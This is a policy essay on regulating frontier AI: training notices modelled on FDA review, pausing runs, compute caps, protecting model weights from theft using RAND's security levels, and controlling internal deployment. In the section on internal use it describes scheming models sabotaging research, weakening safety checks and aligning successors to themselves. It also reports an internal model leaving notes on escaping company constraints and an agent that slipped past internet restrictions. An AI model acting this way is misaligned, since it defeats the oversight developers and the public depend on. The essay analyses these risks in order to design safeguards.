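An early proposal for a full licence, *Certified Safe* (2024), has two main gates for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and oversight would continue after that. The paper names five difficulties:

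- companies that deploy a model without approval
- deciding what makes a model ready for deployment
- getting reliable results from experiments on models
- letting safe models skip the process
- keeping the burden of regulation low

Because developers can now gain so much from models they never sell, the training gate has become the more important of the two.

The idea of regulatory review long before sale comes from medicine. A company that wants to try an unapproved drug on people in the United States must first file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The application describes the results of animal tests, how the company makes the drug and how it will run the trial. The company may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects.

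The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. It can do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The company can't proceed until the agency lifts the hold. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the trials test first for basic toxicity, mostly in healthy people, and then for safety and benefit in patients. This usually takes years, and the FDA can intervene throughout.

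Two features of this system would suit AI well. Permission is automatic after 30 days, so a slow agency can't block research by doing nothing. Officials can also put a project on hold because information is missing, without having to prove that the project is dangerous.

The analogy fails because the danger arises at different times. A drug company can invent a molecule, manufacture it and give it to animals without this application, because the drug threatens volunteers only when they take it. A frontier model can become dangerous while the developer is still making it. A review just before the first "trial" would therefore come too late, and the equivalent has to happen before training or before the model gets tools.

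The evidence is also weaker than it is for a drug trial. The FDA reviews a molecule that already exists and will stay the same during the trial, whereas a licence to train concerns a model that does not exist yet and will change every day. The FDA can learn something from animal tests about the dose that might harm a person, but experiments on smaller models may reveal little about abilities that appear only in larger ones.

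A hold protects less, too. Volunteers stop taking the drug when a trial stops, but a halted run leaves the weights in place.

Finally, waiting is a greater burden for AI developers than for drug companies. Carpenter and Ezell argue that most of the cost of drug regulation comes from the experiments, and little from the agency's decision. In the example, a 30-day wait is nearly as long as the pre-training run. Developers could shorten the delay by filing while they are still preparing data and installing chips, but they would often have to describe plans that they later change.

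Requiring a full licence for every large training run looks premature. Developers could instead file a notice that takes effect after 30 days, with officials able to hold the run if the developer's answers are inadequate. This would keep most of what makes the drug system work and give officials experience with real runs before anyone asked them to license one.

### Stopping and restarting a run

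All this assumes that a developer can halt a run and later resume it. OpenAI has done so several times, each time voluntarily. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it described this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems.

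In September the company again paused training of its most capable models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. By November the company had resumed the training without internet access.

Stopping a training run is technically easy because developers save checkpoints, so they lose only the work done since the last one. The larger loss comes from idle chips and the delay. At $3 an hour each, 100,000 idle chips would cost about $7 million a day, or about $100 million for a two-week pause. This is an upper estimate, since a developer could use many of the chips to serve customers during the pause.

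Restarting is harder than stopping because somebody has to decide what has changed. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new systems first, which seems right. Halting every use of a model would also halt the experiments that might show how to make it safe. A stop order should therefore list the work that may continue and the conditions for resuming the rest.

Anthropic, by contrast, delayed a run that had not started. It moved pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company is continuing small-scale research and might wait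 longer if its safeguards are not ready in January.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. It adds that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay, though it accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. A compulsory notice would solve this problem with little effort, because an official would have the planned date on file.

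These pauses also show why developers might want a common rule. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has also cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared standards, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026). A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that may be taking greater risks, but it loses much less if the same rule makes them pause too.

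### Limiting the compute for capability research

Officials could also slow a company's research as a whole, without judging each training run. Larsen and Dean proposed this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert the chip hours to a common unit and sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. It would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

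In one proposal's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. The proposal would cap the capability share at 15% from January 2027, and the company could move the freed compute to serving customers and safety work. Work that helps both safety and capability would count as capability research, which would make the cap harder to evade but restrict some useful safety work.

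Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates sharply.

Any such estimate depends on how research speed responds to compute. Parrack's rule of thumb, that speed grows with about the square root of compute, allows a rough check. A cut from 64% to 15% leaves a company with about 23% of its former research compute, so its research would go about half as fast, and a year's work would take about two years. The one-year delay is therefore plausible if the explosion would otherwise be about a year away, but too high if it would be only six months away. Larsen and Dean may have reached their figure differently.

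The estimate also depends on companies complying and on their total compute not growing too fast. The cap limits a share, so a company that doubles its chips also doubles the compute it may spend on capability research. If its total compute doubled every year, 15% of it would match the original 64% after about two years. Better algorithms would erode the cap as they erode a compute threshold, although slower research should also delay those algorithms.

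*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the same group, avoids some of the sorting. It suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for secret capability research. Auditors would not have to decide whether the published work was really about safety, because a company gains little by publishing its best methods for everyone to copy.

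Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a direct limit on risk, judged by outside assessors from safety cases, and give less than 1% existential risk per month as an example. A steady 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), which is a great deal of risk for a law to allow. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to enforce the limit, and they admit that subjective assessments leave more room for government incompetence or abuse. A share of compute is a cruder target, but an auditor can count it.

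There is also disagreement about how much a year's delay would help. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to improve alignment. Larsen and Dean think one year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

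## Protecting model weights from theft

Pausing a training run or blocking the release of a finished model leaves the weights on the developer's servers. A thief who copies them gets most of what the developer paid for and can start using the model almost at once.

### What a thief gains

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and the work of collecting data and improving the training methods. The thief still needs chips to run the model and has to know how its parts fit together, though it may be possible to work that out from the weights. The study estimates running costs at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $7 for a million words.

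The developer also cannot see how people use a stolen copy of its model. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that this was possible partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. Nobody oversees a stolen copy, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could distribute it widely with its safeguards removed.

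Stealing a developer's training methods benefits a thief more slowly than stealing model weights, because the thief still has to buy chips and train a model. But methods are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. By contrast, the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read or copy the whole file.

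Distillation requires only a model's answers, so an imitator can do it without a break-in. ChinaTalk describes one campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges. The imitator doesn't get the original model, and the developer can make further imitation harder by changing what its service reveals. OpenAI says that testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that such measures will be enough, because customers can still see the code a model writes and many of the actions it takes.

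A release veto helps against distillation but not against theft, and revoking an approval later doesn't stop a thief either. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug regulator can take an approved product off the market. An AI regulator could likewise order a developer to stop selling a model, but someone who has stolen the weights never needed the approval and can run the model without the developer's servers.

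### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It then sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each group.

| Level | What the system can probably stop | Who the attackers might be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
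| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, when they give a target top priority |

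Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, the developer keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of controlled servers. At SL3, fewer people have access, and they use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, while SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, weights that aren't serving customers stay on a network with no outside connection. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

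RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two security levels and disagreed more about each level above them. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a legislature that copied them into law would be relying on them for more than RAND intended.

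Attackers have also become more capable since RAND wrote the lists. RAND associated large stocks of unknown software flaws with states, but by 2026 GPT-6 Astra could find such flaws by itself. A criminal group with a comparable model would be much closer to a state's abilities. A system that met SL3 in 2024 might no longer do so, even if it had not changed.

### Thefts and security in 2025 and 2026

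The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These involved a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. But Meta had already shared its model with outside researchers, and Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked its model, so neither case seems to have needed a break-in.

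In October 2026, attackers reached some model weights at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two breaches that month. In the second, the intruders got in through an outside cloud provider and accessed datasets and other AI-related data. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) and the Russian business site Инк report that the affected data included model weights. Fireworks gives developers access to open models, so these may have been customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. A security rule for frontier models would still have to cover hosts and suppliers, because a copy they hold is as useful to a thief as the developer's own.

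The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced attackers also go undiscovered for years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers' security commitments vary and that some developers have made none. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4. It designed them to protect against non-state attackers and did not claim they would stop a state or a sophisticated insider. The protections fall short of RAND's full Security Level 3 (SL3), which includes protection against insiders.

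*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's promise to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The promise takes effect only "if and when" the developer sees evidence that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas, and by then it already has a model worth stealing. The assessment scored this developer at 0% for quantitative security thresholds because it set none.

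Outsiders can't easily check how secure these companies are. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk about data centres and model weights, says that nobody publicly states where developers stand on RAND's scale. She adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's second level, SL2, requires developers to keep weights only on servers, so a company that allows this would not reach it.

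Standards for the highest security level are at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, sets out requirements for AI data centres. These requirements are meant to be easy to update and compatible with productive research. American state laws don't require developers to reach a particular security level.

### How the risk grows with time

Suppose the chance that somebody steals a model's weights is 12% every year. This figure is illustrative because nobody has measured the real one. The chance of a theft within *t* years is then 1 − 0.88ᵗ. For a model that exists for six months before release, this is 1 − 0.88⁰·⁵, or 6.2%. If a regulator then takes 90 days to review the model, the chance of a theft before release rises to about 9%. The table also shows the chances if better security halves the yearly figure.

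| Time the weights have existed | Chance of theft at 12% a year | Chance of theft at 6% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Six months plus a 90-day review | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Two years | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| Five years | 47.2% | 26.6% |

The risk of theft keeps growing as long as the developer holds unpublished weights, whether the regulator refuses or approves the model. Deleting every copy ends the risk. Publishing the weights also ends it, but only because a thief can then download them like anyone else.

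A review therefore adds to the total risk of theft only if it makes the developer keep the weights for longer. But it does increase the chance that a theft happens before release, when other organisations have had little opportunity to prepare for the model's abilities. Better security can more than offset this increase. With a 6% yearly chance of theft, the weights face less risk over the whole period, including the review, than they would in six months at a yearly chance of 12%.

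If a regulator demanded its own copy of the model for the 90 days, and that copy was as exposed as the developer's, the chance of a theft before release would rise from 9.1% to 11.9%. The regulator could avoid the added risk by testing the model on the developer's computers.

In practice, the yearly chance of theft would not be constant. Thieves would probably become more interested once they knew what a model could do, and METR accepts that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection. Release also makes the weights harder to isolate, because the model has to answer customers over the internet. RAND did not think that standard products and methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A model with no customers can be easier to protect, unless the developer's own staff use it so heavily that they need constant access.

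### Designing a security requirement

A security requirement should start before training, because a thief could take a checkpoint during the run and some protections have to be built into the data centre. RAND expected parts of SL5 could take years to put in place. A regulator that waited for a dangerous test result would then have to choose between stopping the work and accepting weak security for a long time.

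The regulator would have to set the security level before training, based on the developer's forecast, and adjust it after testing. RAND suggests that developers could protect potentially risky models by default until somebody has assessed them. This is sensible because a developer can relax security if a model turns out to be harmless, but can't retrieve a dangerous model once it has been stolen.

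*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights and training process. The rules could become more specific and stricter as models became more capable. Officials would learn which security practices are normal before writing detailed standards. But a company with poor security could meet the first version of the rule by describing that security accurately.

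The law could require a fixed list of controls, such as background checks and a limit on the number of copies of the weights. An inspector can check these fairly easily, and the company knows what to do. But RAND warns that overly prescriptive rules can draw attention away from an organisation's own weaknesses, and a strong defence in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A list also becomes outdated as attackers improve.

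Alternatively, the law could specify a type of attacker and require the developer to show that its security would stop them. The EU's Code of Practice uses a version of this approach, asking signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This lets engineers choose the means, but it is difficult to prove that a defence works. Even if hired testers fail to steal the weights, a better-funded attacker might succeed.

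It seems best to combine the two by requiring a short list of basic controls from every covered developer and naming the type of attacker each must defend against, based on how dangerous its model is. The regulator can take the attacker types from RAND's scale and use RAND's lists of measures as guidance that it revises often.

The choice of tester should depend on the attacker. A developer's own staff can check basic controls, though RAND recommends outside reviews from SL2 upwards. At SL3, it calls for a well-funded external team to examine the system with access to its design and code, and also test what an insider could do. At SL4, the testers need experience with intelligence agencies. Few private firms could imitate an attack by a leading state, so a government agency would probably have to take part at the highest levels.

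A foreign developer might not want that agency to learn where its defences are weak. Another government might not trust the results, which would matter if countries ever agreed to limit AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights in a small number of data centres, with security that another party can verify. Fewer sites would also make domestic inspections easier.

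### The rules for dangerous pathogens

The United States already regulates the possession of some materials that would be dangerous if stolen. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, covers certain pathogens and toxins, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress passed a law in 2002 that extended the rules on transferring these agents to cover possessing them as well. With some exceptions, a laboratory that holds them must now register even if it never intends to sell or release anything.

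| Duty | For a listed pathogen | A possible version for model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | A laboratory registers before it holds the pathogen | A developer registers before training and lists every site that will hold a copy |
| Checks on people | The FBI screens everyone with access | Officials screen everyone who can copy the full weights |
| Security plan | The laboratory writes a plan for its own site and reviews it every year | The plan names the attackers it should stop and covers old checkpoints and helpful-only versions |
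| Inspection | Officials can inspect without notice | Officials can check copies, access records and the results of attempted break-ins |
| Theft or loss | The laboratory reports it immediately and files a form within seven days | The developer reports a suspected theft immediately and sends a fuller account within seven days |

A laboratory must report a theft or loss even if nobody has fallen ill and even if it later recovers the material. A rule for model weights should work the same way, unlike the state laws that require a report only after death or injury. The first notice could include just the model, the time of discovery and the name of someone officials can call. It should go to the AI regulator and to an agency that can investigate and warn likely targets, such as the FBI in the United States. Officials could keep the notice confidential while they look for the thief.

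Fireworks noticed suspicious activity on 24 October and published its account of the second breach 16 days later, on 9 November. It had told at least some customers earlier, since the software company Cursor warned its own customers on 30 October. If officials heard about stolen frontier weights only after 16 days, a thief would have ample time to use them.

Even if developers report a theft as soon as they discover it, they might not discover it for years. Copying a file leaves the original untouched, so nothing goes missing. Stolen pathogens can be similarly hard to notice, because a thief can grow a large amount from a sample too small for anybody to miss. The law should therefore require developers to record who has access to the weights and to search regularly for signs of intrusion.

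Deciding what to cover is harder for AI than for pathogens. The pathogen rules use a published list of agents, which officials update periodically. A list of models would be outdated within months, so the AI rules would need to cover models based on compute, test results or both. But only a few companies train frontier models, while the pathogen programme oversees hundreds of laboratories, so an AI regulator could inspect each company much more often.

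The pathogen programme has also had serious failures. In 2015 the Defense Department admitted that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years sent out samples of live anthrax that it believed was dead. The laboratory was registered, but that didn't help once its staff wrongly classified the material as harmless. A developer could make a similar mistake by moving an early checkpoint to a less secure server before testing how capable it is. Developers should have to keep a checkpoint under full protection until they have tested or deleted it.

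### What strong security costs

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted the number must fall drastically, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. Researchers need to run experiments on a model, and waiting for permission or for a busy colleague would slow them down. RAND thinks developers could ease much of this conflict with restricted software that lets researchers use the model but not copy it.

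The experts also disagreed about limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought these limits would prevent theft with little inconvenience, while others expected them to be ineffective and very disruptive. The experts agreed far more about confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. They regarded it as an important next step, though it wasn't ready for full use in mid-2024.

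Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protecting training methods against the strongest states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Such rules could drive away researchers who are used to discussing ideas freely. A regulator should probably require this level of security only for models whose theft could cause very great harm.

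Restricting a powerful model to a few people can also be dangerous, because fewer colleagues will notice if one of those people misuses it or if the company hides a problem. Fewer people should therefore be able to copy the weights than to see how the company uses the model. The company can share usage records with staff who have no access to the weights.

Security depends on limiting how many people have access, and outside evaluators add to that number. METR acknowledges that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. But most tests don't require evaluators to have the weights. Evaluators can send the model tasks through the developer's restricted software, using a helpful-only version if refusals would interfere with the test. If a test involves further training, evaluators can specify the data and method, and the developer can run the training on its own machines. Evaluators then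 have to trust that the developer gave them the right model and followed their instructions.

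## Controlling use inside the developer

Strong security keeps outsiders away from the weights, but the developer's staff still use the model, often with fewer restrictions than any customer. Customers send requests through an interface that limits and records them, while an employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to new tools, or use a helpful-only version.

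Employees can also give a model permissions that would be reckless to offer customers. Kwon and Casper mention access to private code, the ability to change experimental code and launch training runs, and links to other internal models that let one system decide which others to call. According to IT之家, OpenAI staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Someone using a model with these permissions could cause harm deliberately, or by accident through badly written instructions.

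In-house models also have no fixed versions. A research team changes a model from day to day and can split its own copy into several unannounced variants.

Internal use has some safety advantages. The company knows who its users are, and OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. But everyone who sees the results works for the company. When a released model misbehaves, customers, researchers, journalists or competitors may notice. Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders get no such signals from an internal model.

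### The scale of internal use in 2026

Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's own software. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

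The companies measured all of this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads. It is also hard to tell from the figures how much faster the research goes. If coding takes half of a research team's time and Claude does 80% of the coding instantly, the team's work takes 60% as long as before. The team is then about 1.7 times as fast, or less if people have to check the code.

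Anthropic's estimates of its own pace are similar. In September it found no sustained doubling. In its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, it estimated the pace at 1.5 times the earlier rate or more, and then at about 1.7 times, as thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a newer estimate of about double, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which includes results from unreleased models.

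Employees' impressions are much less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that AI is speeding up the research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

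### Apollo Research's two scenarios

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect the most capable models to appear first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. They focus on two ways this could go badly.

In one scenario, a company loses control of its own research. It uses a model to design, train and check the next model without realising that the first is "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The model behaves well in tests, so the company gives it more permissions and computing power. It can then use its position to weaken the safety checks or shape its successor to share its goals, and the successor takes over the next round of research.

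Transformer suggests that a model might sabotage research by altering a few numbers, hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards dead ends. Such subtle sabotage would be hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer to a research question beforehand. The model might resist oversight without malice, as a side effect of trying too hard to complete its instructions.

This scenario depends heavily on internal use, because a model can't tamper with its successor's training unless someone gives it a role in that training. A release veto would come too late, because the damaged successor might already exist by then. But restricting internal use would still leave other ways to lose control. Released models also write code for other AI developers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, not doing the company's work.

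There is some early evidence of the behaviour. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, explaining how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. That is still far from secretly training a successor. Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without people but could in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

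The other scenario is a hidden concentration of power. Internal models speed up a company's research until it is far ahead of everyone else, while the public sees only its older products. The company, or a few people who control it, could gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions before voters, courts or the government understood what had happened.

The secrecy in this scenario depends on internal use. A company could also become very powerful by selling its best model openly, but competitors and officials would then know roughly what the model could do. thezvi observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. This scenario is more speculative than loss of control because the company would also have to turn a research lead into political power, and it isn't clear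 how easily it could do that.

A release veto might increase the risk from internal use. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. If a regulator blocks a model's release for six months and the company uses the model throughout, the company has six more months in which nobody else has anything as good.

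### Apollo's recommendations

Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, on the assumption that each will have holes:

- Companies should extend their safety policies to internal use, and test a model for scheming before staff start using it.
- They should decide who may use which model and for what, with access depending on need and possibly on security clearance.
- A dedicated team should supervise internal use day to day, and a separate board should oversee the decisions to allow it.
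- Before internal use begins, the company should write a system card describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.
- Companies and governments should plan together for emergencies that get past all of this.

These recommendations are for companies, although Stix and colleagues don't claim that companies are the best place to intervene. They suggest a bargain in which a developer tells the government about its internal models in return for access to energy and help with security.

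The first three recommendations address the risk of a scheming model, which the company itself presumably wants to avoid. They do much less to address a concentration of power, because an internal board is unlikely to expose the company that appointed it. People outside the company would reliably find out only through the system card. If the card goes to a single agency under strict secrecy, the public still has to trust that agency not to exploit what it learns.

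### Separating use from testing

A law on internal use has to say when use begins. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that develops it. Read literally, that could include a tester's first experiment. Kwon and Casper add that the system must be performing tasks and generating value, which excludes tools still under construction. OpenAI sets the threshold at "practical work" by employees, but its research stage also covers models that staff "use" in sandboxes, and a company could classify a lot of work as sandbox use.

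How people use a model's output may be a better way to distinguish testing from deployment. They are testing the model if they use its answers only to learn about it, and deploying it if they use the answers for anything else or let it act on systems outside a sealed environment. The July cyber evaluation would then be a badly contained test, while a trial in which twenty engineers "evaluate" a new coding model and keep the code it writes would be deployment.

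Some less obvious uses would also count as internal use. A model that grades another model's attempts during reinforcement learning affects that model's weights, even if no employee reads the grades, and so does a model that writes training data. A scheming model could use either role to influence its successor, so a definition limited to employees talking to a model would leave out the most important uses.

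### Sorting uses by permissions and stakes

A company can't reasonably prepare a long safety case before every routine use of a model, such as tidying a spreadsheet. Requirements for internal use should depend on what the model can do and how much damage it could cause.

| Tier | What the model can do | What the developer needs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Answer questions without tools, leaving a person to act on the answer | Capability tests and a record of who uses the model |
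| Supervised work | Read code and propose changes that a person must approve | Tests for deception and sabotage as well |
| Independent work | Act for hours with tools, internet access or access to company systems | A safety case, live monitoring and a reliable way to stop the model |
| Work on AI or its controls | Start training runs, change training data, grade other models, or edit monitoring and security software | A safety case that an outside reviewer has accepted, and a second person's approval for each major action |

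A model without tools can still help a malicious employee plan a biological attack, so versions that don't refuse harmful requests need separate limits on who may use them, even in the lowest tier. If a model that only proposes code can instruct an agent that launches training runs, the combined system belongs in the top tier.

The human approval in the second tier is weaker than it looks. A person who approves hundreds of changes a day may stop reading them, and staff have a great deal to read when a model writes over 80% of their company's code. A developer could test its reviewers by planting faults in the proposed changes and counting how many they catch. If they miss too many, the model is effectively working independently and should meet the requirements for the third tier.

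OpenAI already wants structured safety documents before a reinforcement learning run continues, and developers could reuse much of that evidence for internal use. But the argument has to change, because OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. Alignment is difficult to prove if a model can tell when it is being tested and behave accordingly. In the top tier, the safety case should therefore show that the precautions would work even if the model were scheming.

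Being able to stop a model quickly is one such precaution. IT之家 describes a "control room" at OpenAI that can cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own switch. The same arrangement would suit agents in the upper two tiers.

Outside review would need far more people than governments now have. According to Transformer, a single AI Science Advisor reviews the confidential risk reports that developers send to California. One person could not also judge every safety case for internal use, which is a good reason to reserve outside approval for the top tier.

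### Widening access and reassessing

Within each tier, a developer can begin with a few users and add more as evidence accumulates, but a large expansion requires a lot of evidence. If 3,000 work sessions pass without a serious incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. At 100,000 sessions a week, that could still mean up to about 100 serious incidents a week.

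The calculation also assumes that the monitors notice every incident and that later sessions resemble the early ones. A scheming model might wait to misbehave until it had more access. Success in a small trial therefore supports doubling or tripling the number of users, but it is weak support for giving the model to the whole company at once or adding permissions at the same time.

The developer should reassess the model when it receives further training, gains a tool or permission, becomes able to instruct other agents, or loses a safeguard. Minor changes can add up. A model that improved by 1% a day on some measure would be 82% better after 60 days (1.01⁶⁰ ≈ 1.82), though no single day's change would look important. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one assessed, not just with the previous day's. Reassessing on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly for models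 that train continuously, would catch changes that nobody thought to report.

A failed reassessment should move the model down a tier while the developer investigates. OpenAI did something like this after the GitHub incident, when it withdrew a model and later restored limited access. An employee known as Roon, quoted by Transformer, took it as a good sign that the company had removed a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress. It is a good sign, but the company could have chosen to keep the model in use.

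### Minimum waits and the nine-month lag

In November 2026 Anna Wang proposed a simpler rule. Developers would file a fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, then wait 10 days before using the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The wait could later rise to 90 days.

A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the whole file. Changing even one weight produces a different code, and nobody can work out the weights from the code. The auditor can later check that the model in use is one the company registered, and when it was registered, without holding a copy. But the auditor can't use fingerprints to find a checkpoint the company never registered. The rule also has to deal with small repairs, since every corrected copy has a new fingerprint and under a strict reading would have to wait another 10 days.

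Anthropic adopted a narrower wait on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Other internal work can apparently go ahead. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists speed limits on self-improvement among his five principles for legislation, and The Straits Times reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that minimum, though he says it may get longer.

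Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer delay, perhaps nine months from the end of training, for any model that a company uses in AI research. They want the delay to slow the cycle in which AI improves AI. It would also postpone when a model is capable enough to sabotage research and align the next model to itself.

How much capability a developer gives up by waiting depends on how fast models improve. A common measure of improvement is the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *D* days, a model that is *w* days old can handle tasks 2^(−*w*/*D*) times as long as the newest model can. The table uses 30-day months and shows doubling times of four months, which is close to the recent rate, and two months.

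| Wait | Task length compared with the newest model, doubling every four months | The same, doubling every two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days (Wang's starting point) | 94% | 89% |
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 92% | 85% |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 71% | 50% |
| 90 days (the upper figure for both Wang and Amodei) | 59% | 35% |
| Nine months (Lifland and colleagues) | 21% | 4% |

The table treats progress as smooth, but models arrive in steps, so the actual loss would be zero on some days and large on others. Task length also doesn't measure research speed. Staff might hardly notice an 8% reduction in task length, and after a 21% reduction they would still have a capable assistant.

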